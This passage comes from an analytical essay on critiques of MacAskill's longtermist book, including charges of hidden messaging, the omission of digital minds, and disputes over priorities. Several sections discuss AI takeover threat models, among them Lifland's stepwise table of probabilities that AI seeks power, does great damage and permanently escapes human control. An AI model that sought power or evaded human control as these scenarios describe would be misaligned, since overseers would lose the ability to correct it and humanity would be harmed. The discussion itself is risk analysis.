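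Some of the other examples are weak. Torres guesses that Ord put existential risk at one in six because everyone knows the odds of Russian roulette, but offers no evidence of how Ord chose the number. Torres also presents "maximizing the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists" as the movement's ultimate aim, but the phrase comes from one author's discussion of whether to spend money now or invest it.

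*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman 2023) provides more systematic evidence. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, followed the movement's online writing for four years and analysed 4,836 documents. She found that its message to newcomers and the general public was about giving effectively to the poor, while its message to committed members was about AI and existential risk. Beckstead, for example, presented himself in the media as focused on ending global poverty while he was writing about existential risk. His donations suggest that he was sincere, but his account was incomplete. Gleiberman worked from public documents, calls the longtermist agenda "hidden in plain sight", and doesn't doubt that members are sincere. Her evidence therefore supports the charge that the movement played down this agenda much better than the charge that it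 concealed it.

MacAskill has since criticised effective altruism's public relations himself. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) recalls an earlier hope that "careful brand management" would make nearly everyone like the movement. He also attacks the "PR mentality" that he thinks it adopted after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022. He was writing about the movement as a whole, not the definition of longtermism, but he plainly thinks worries about the movement's image have some basis.

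So he chose the weak definition in large part for its appeal, and he said so publicly at the time. A person can want a word to be popular and still be honest about what they believe. Reich and Manuali accept that philosophers may write popular versions of their positions, as long as these don't hide the real argument.

### The sentence about tie-breakers

Critics who make this charge think a passage in Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft reveals the real argument. Greaves and MacAskill write there that when we evaluate actions, we can often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the first hundred or even thousand years, and that "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers". *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, presents this as an implication of the strong view about value. The 2021 version of the paper omits the passage. When Samuel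 asked why, MacAskill said that he and Greaves had feared it was "misleading". Samuel disagreed, arguing that the passage describes where the argument logically leads. Reich and Manuali take MacAskill's answer to mean that the passage wasn't cut for philosophical reasons.

The passage could mislead, though, because out of context it reads like permission to ignore everyone alive. Greaves and MacAskill were discussing how to use whatever money or time someone has set aside for doing the most good, not how much to set aside. They could have prevented this misreading by adding a sentence instead of deleting one, and the deletion removed the clearest statement of what the strong view implies.

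The revision kept the idea. Under the definition it retained, the best option must be close to the best for the far future, so near-term effects can only decide between options that already do well by that measure. MacAskill's 2019 post suggests almost the same approach, which is to look first at what happens after a thousand years and then use the short-run effects to choose among the best options. He edited that post in November 2021 and left the passage in, which is hard to explain if he was trying to hide the idea.

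Whether the book's conclusions depend on the strong view is a separate question. *A case against strong longtermism*, also on the EA Forum, argues that the strong view is distinctive in how little it takes to justify spending money on the long-term future. Someone who only wants to protect their own grandchildren can agree with MacAskill that pandemics and AI deserve more attention. But once the remaining risk to those grandchildren was tiny, they would have no reason to keep paying to reduce it, while a strong longtermist would.

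### Digital people

Torres's main example of an omission from the book is digital people. Greaves and MacAskill had written in 2021 that about 10⁴⁵ of them could live in the Milky Way, a figure for one possible future, not the expected number. Torres says the book mentions digital minds only as a way to keep technology advancing, since they could replace human researchers. When a Reddit user asked MacAskill whether he covered the subject, adding that most people find it "too crazy-weird", he said he had really wanted to but "ended up just not having space". Torres guesses that MacAskill was afraid of sounding strange.

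Lack of space is not a wholly convincing reason, since the book has 352 pages and uses four of them for rows of stick figures that each represent ten billion people. But Torres's guess has problems too, because MacAskill kept the digital researchers, who are hardly less strange than the subject he omitted, and his Reddit reply linked to a paper that Bostrom co-wrote about sharing the world with digital minds. Both explanations may be partly true, since it takes many pages to make an unfamiliar idea believable. Without drafts or letters from the time, we can't tell why he omitted the subject.

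The omission makes less difference to the argument than one might expect. As before, $100 spent on preventing extinction beats malaria nets if it cuts the risk by more than 0.025/N, where N is the expected number of future people. If the book's eighty trillion future people have a one-in-ten chance of existing, and we ignore every other possibility, N is eight trillion and the threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Greaves and MacAskill's guess for work on AI is 10⁻¹², more than 300 times higher. So AI work beats nets on the book's own population figure, even without digital people.

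Digital people and space settlement do give the argument far more room for error, so MacAskill gave his readers a weaker argument than he had by leaving digital people out. With N at 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI work would still beat nets even if the guess about AI were almost 40 trillion times too high. With N at eight trillion, nets would win if the guess were a little over 300 times too high, which is a small margin for a guess.

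The omission matters more for how readers picture the future. If digital people are possible, they might vastly outnumber children like the one who cuts herself on MacAskill's broken bottle. A reader could care about that child and still doubt that a computer could be conscious, or see no reason to fill computers with minds. Torres is right that such a reader would want to know about digital people. But the August article goes too far in treating longtermism as, by definition, a commitment to creating as many of them as possible. MacAskill's weak and strong definitions don't mention them, and someone who thinks machines can never be conscious can accept either one.

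### Radical or ordinary

Reich and Manuali argue that MacAskill must choose between strong longtermism, a radical view that few people would share, and a weak version that tells people what they already believe, because nobody thinks that future generations count for nothing. Anyone who worries about AI and pandemics for the sake of people alive today can reach the same conclusions without calling themselves a longtermist.

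The best reply is that people can agree with an idea and still do almost nothing about it. A commenter on Manheim's post pointed out that Ord has suggested the world spend about 0.1% of its income on reducing existential risk. That would be roughly $100 billion a year, about 500 times what Balwit counted for all longtermist causes. Manheim proposed giving the near and the far future about equal weight, which would also mean far more spending on existential risk but would still let people ask whether a sacrifice today was worth making. The weak view is also a substantive claim in theory, since many economists discount the distant future almost to nothing.

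Reich and Manuali can reply that concern for people alive today already justifies most of this spending. That is probably true of AI and pandemics, but not of everything. Another commenter, who works on AI risk, said that longtermism mattered most to him for projects such as refuges, which would save a few people from a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone else. A refuge does little for the billions outside it, so its value depends mostly on the survivors' descendants. Reich and Manuali mention a similar case, MacAskill's wish to leave some fossil fuels in the ground so that survivors of a collapse could restart the Industrial Revolution.

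The weak view still doesn't specify how much people should give up. On the last page of the book, in a line that Samuel quotes, MacAskill asks what people today should be willing to sacrifice for future generations and says he doesn't know. He could consistently say this while thinking the strong view is probably right, but a reader deciding where to donate $10,000 would want to know whether he does.

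## How journalists and reviewers explained the gap between the book and EA's priorities

Reviewers of *What We Owe the Future* noticed another gap, separate from the one between weak and strong longtermism. MacAskill gives much of the book to changing society's values, with the campaign against slavery as his main example, while most longtermists were working on something else. Kelsey Piper, in *What We Owe The Future*, a review for the magazine Asterisk with the same title as the book, reports that most of the EA money and attention not devoted to present-day causes goes to AI and biosecurity, chiefly to prevent extinction. (Present-day causes still received most of EA's money in 2022, according to Samuel.)

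Part of this gap comes from how the book classifies AI risk. MacAskill discusses AI outside his chapter on extinction because he thinks AI systems that took over would carry on civilisation in some form, so he treats a takeover as affecting which civilisation continues. But Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, points out that the book discusses AI that entrenches its makers' values before AI that escapes their control, though Lifland considers loss of control the much larger danger.

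Lifland, a forecaster who shares MacAskill's concern for future people, worried that newcomers would feel "bait-and-switched" when they joined an EA group and found that most members ranked AI risk first. He wanted MacAskill to be clearer about priorities, and recommended Ord's *The Precipice* for talented students instead of MacAskill's book. He didn't accuse anyone of misleading newcomers on purpose. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile article, uses the same phrase to accuse the movement's leaders of recruiting people to fight poverty when their real interest was AI.

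### Managed messaging

Gideon Lewis-Kraus examined how the movement handles its public statements in *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, his New Yorker profile of MacAskill (August 2022). In passages that effective altruists quoted on the EA Forum, dissident members told him that their leaders would say anything in public to do more good. He thought some of their suspicions, such as the rumours of secret councils, were overstated. But he described a core group that controlled public messaging, whose members had debated how to say that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI "without sounding like denialists or jerks". He also wondered whether MacAskill had taken him swimming in a freezing lake as a deliberate attempt to seem spontaneous.

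One reader who reviewed the profile concluded that Lewis-Kraus had considered and rejected the possibility of bad faith. The reader also complained that Lewis-Kraus hadn't raised such doubts in his profile of a businessman, who presumably filtered what he said just as much. None of the quoted passages is about the book's choice of topics.

People who debate how to phrase an unpopular opinion may well hold it sincerely. The book's message on climate change was also poorly managed, if anyone managed it at all. MacAskill writes that he finds it hard to see how even 7 to 9.5 degrees of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* (2022) cites this passage as an example of his "nonchalance".

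The dissidents' suspicion has a basis in philosophy. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) suggests that effective altruism is partly esoteric, meaning that it partly gives its followers reason not to teach it openly. He argues that doing the most good requires people to think indirectly, using that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. They can be open about doing this, but they may choose their public statements the same way, and outsiders will then struggle to tell whether they believe a statement or make it because it is useful.

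None of these critics has produced a draft or letter showing that MacAskill played down extinction to avoid alarming readers, or a private estimate of AI risk well above his published one. Either would be strong evidence that he managed his public message.

The closest thing to such evidence is in the book itself. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that MacAskill admits to playing down biological weapons because al-Qaeda apparently started a weapons programme after reading alarming articles in the Western press. MacAskill did therefore adjust his message on one of the movement's two main priorities, but he did it to avoid giving terrorists ideas, and he told his readers.

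Alexander also says openly that EA's leaders asked members to order the book months in advance, and he calls MacAskill's assurance that he isn't asking people to sacrifice present needs for future ones "good PR". He wishes MacAskill had answered the critics directly by arguing that, if future people matter, it isn't insensitive to care about them even when present people lose something as a result. Still, he mostly agrees with the assurance, because he thinks longtermism rarely supports anything that concern for people alive today wouldn't also support.

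### Three per cent or thirty-five

Piper has a simpler explanation, that MacAskill disagrees with most other longtermists about AI. In an endnote, he puts the chance that AI systems take control from humanity this century at around 3%. She says most longtermists are substantially more pessimistic.

Lifland puts it at 35%. He gets there with a framework from Carlsmith, multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

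| Step, by 2100 | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, and outperforms humans at gaining power | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 85% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look safe | 75% |
| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 80% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

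A forecasting group that includes Lifland estimated 25%. Carlsmith first estimated 5% for the period to 2070 and later raised his estimate to above 10%, so MacAskill's 3% was low but not wildly so.

A difference of this size changes what one should work on. Halving a 35% risk removes 17.5 percentage points, while halving a 3% risk removes 1.5. Piper explains that it also changes the value of moral progress. If people soon build extremely powerful AI and know how to give it the goals they choose, the values they hold then could govern the future for a very long time, so improving those values is urgent. If they don't know how, the AI will pursue goals that nobody chose, and better human values won't help. MacAskill thinks the first case is much more likely, which explains his emphasis on values without assuming that he wanted to hide AI risk. His chapter on technological stagnation has a similar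 explanation, since he gives stagnation a 35% chance this century and Lifland gives it 5%.

If the disagreement is honest, MacAskill should say the same things to people who don't need a gentle introduction, and he does. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction*, a later EA Forum post, asks why longtermists have shifted towards other dangers, such as a small group of people using AI to seize power. MacAskill replied that AI safety is about who guides the future, "not about whether there's a long-term future or not". That is the book's position, and he was putting it to readers likely to dispute it. He thought there was less than a 1% chance that something would happen by 2100 to prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, but more than a 50% chance that something would meaningfully affect how good its long-term future is.

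He also estimated that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as work against concentrated power did, so he still disagreed with the movement's spending years after the book. The post's author suspects that some of the wider shift has social causes. Many people outside the movement find concentrated power a more plausible worry than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise it. That incentive might explain why others moved towards his view, but he held that view before they did.

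Piper also criticizes the book. She says it presents itself as an introduction to longtermism, so the number that explains why MacAskill's priorities differ from most longtermists' shouldn't be in an endnote. She is also unconvinced by his case for changing values. She argues that the abolitionists did immense good, but mostly for enslaved people and their children and grandchildren, and that MacAskill doesn't estimate how often people who set out to change the distant future succeed. A sincere author could make these mistakes.

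### Three stops on one line

Samuel pictures longtermism as a railway with three stations. The first two are weak and strong longtermism. The third, which she calls "galaxy-brain longtermism", is the view that people should take big risks to make the future utopian as well as to ensure that it exists. She thinks the book mostly recommends weak longtermism, and that some critics attack MacAskill for views from the later stations. But she doesn't much blame them, because the ideas at each station lead towards the next.

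This explains why the book asks less of people than the academic papers do, but not why the book and the movement emphasise different dangers. People at any of the three stops can put AI first, and so can people who aren't longtermists. Samuel interviewed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who made AI risk her main research focus because she thought human-level AI might arrive as soon as 2040, within many living people's lifetimes.

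The best evidence that longtermists really hold a range of positions would be longtermists telling each other that they are more confident of the weak view than the strong one. MacAskill did this in a comment on *Long-termism vs existential risk*, a forum post by Alexander. He wrote that he prefers to promote the weak claim because he has "a higher credence in it", and because it gets almost all the value anyway. The first reason is sound. If the future is *the* key priority, it is also *a* key priority, so the weak claim must be at least as likely as the strong one. The second reason is about results, like some of the reasons he gave in 2019.

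One reason to accept the first stop and go no further is that it seems absurd to chase tiny chances of enormous benefits. MacAskill told Samuel that he wouldn't endorse longtermism if it depended on such chances, and cited AI researchers who put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5%. But the chance that a particular donor prevents the catastrophe is far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill themselves guess that $100 spent on AI cuts the risk by one part in a trillion. They could reply that one vote in a large election is also very unlikely to change the result, and that many small contributions add up. Still, a donor who won't act on such odds has a reason to stay at the first stop.

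Another reason is that people needn't put everyone's interests into a single sum. If they do, longtermism always takes priority. Cotra helped Open Philanthropy divide its money without such a sum. It would start with how plausible it found each outlook, move some money towards unusually good opportunities, and then give longtermism a bonus because more is at stake. The method doesn't fix the size of the bonus, and Samuel objects that whoever has power will decide which outlooks count. But the method lets a donor care a great deal about the future and still buy bed nets.

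Alexander rejects the astronomical-stakes argument for a different reason. He describes a world of five billion extremely happy people and asks whether to add another five billion who are slightly less happy, which would harm nobody. One could then even out everybody's happiness at a level a little above the new average, which also looks like an improvement. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion, and MacAskill is willing to accept it. Alexander would refuse the first step. He would rather deny that creating happy people is praiseworthy, though he finds this slightly awkward, and the argument fails without that premise.

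MacAskill also rejects Samuel's third stop, the galaxy-brain view. He calls it "mistaken" and says that people should respect moral limits, such as those against harming others, even when breaking them might lead to a better future. When Samuel asked whether excitable technologists would grasp this distinction, MacAskill conceded that it might be "too subtle by half". Readers can weigh these objections only if they know where the argument leads, so Samuel's account doesn't answer Torres's complaint about what the book leaves out.

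### Objections to the doctrine itself

The philosopher Alice Crary says in a note in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that her argument applies to both the weak and the strong view, so it hardly matters to her which one MacAskill put in his book. She argues that longtermists add up wellbeing from an abstract standpoint and can't recognise injustice from there, because that requires knowing the history behind it. In her view, they therefore leave alone the economic system that produces both today's misery and their donors' fortunes. She grants that many longtermists are sincere but doesn't think this helps their case.

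Crary's charge is different from concealment. She would have had just as much to object to if MacAskill had stated the strong view on his first page, although Torres would have had much less. But her argument doesn't apply to every weak longtermist. She credits environmental and anti-racist movements with having long fought for a just and livable future, and a member of such a movement could accept the weak definition while rejecting MacAskill's way of adding up wellbeing.

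She also thinks longtermism owes its success to how well it suits the rich. FTX's charitable fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. These grants show that a rich donor liked the ideas, but not that his money shaped them. Better evidence of influence would be longtermists changing their priorities when their donors did, or dropping a cause because it threatened a donor's business. Piper says effective altruists have worried since the movement began about technologies that could wipe out civilisation, so FTX's money can't have started that concern, though it may have helped it grow.

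In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) extended the argument to AI companies, which she says use longtermism to present their race to build human-level AI as philanthropy. She traces longtermism to the transhumanists of the 1990s and says that Ord's and MacAskill's books "omit all mention of transhumanism". But in her 2023 article she quotes Ord's remark about squandering our legacy as a sign that he sympathises with transforming human nature. On that evidence, Ord included transhumanism's central idea but left out the movement's name and history.

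The New Republic's review makes both kinds of objection. The reviewer dislikes the "billionaire politics" of longtermism and also calls the mild version "a kind of gateway drug". Unlike Piper, the reviewer thinks the book assesses threats much as other longtermist works do. To someone who thinks climate change should come first, a dispute between 3% and 35% may well look minor, since both sides rank AI above climate change. The reviewer's main objection is that the Earth can't sustain endless growth. The review cites a geologist's estimate that replacing fossil fuels would take 940 million tons of nickel, or 400 years of mining at the present rate. If that is right, it is a problem for MacAskill's hopes regardless of how openly he states them.

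Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) continues this line of criticism. According to Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, an unsympathetic but detailed summary of one chapter, Becker interviewed Ord but not MacAskill. As summarised, the chapter adds nothing about why MacAskill wrote his book as he did. Becker argues that both philosophers disagree with mainstream science about extreme climate change, but Del Río Rodríguez found that the notes for this claim lead to a philosopher's book review and an article by Torres.

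Becker's stronger argument comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*. For humanity to last a billion years, its average risk of extinction can't be much higher than one in a billion per year, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could know so far in advance that the risk will stay that low. At a steady risk of one in a million per year, humanity would last about a million years on average, and the expected number of future people would be a thousand times smaller. A commenter replied that settlements on several planets could lower the risk enough, but the case for a billion-year future would then depend on settling space.
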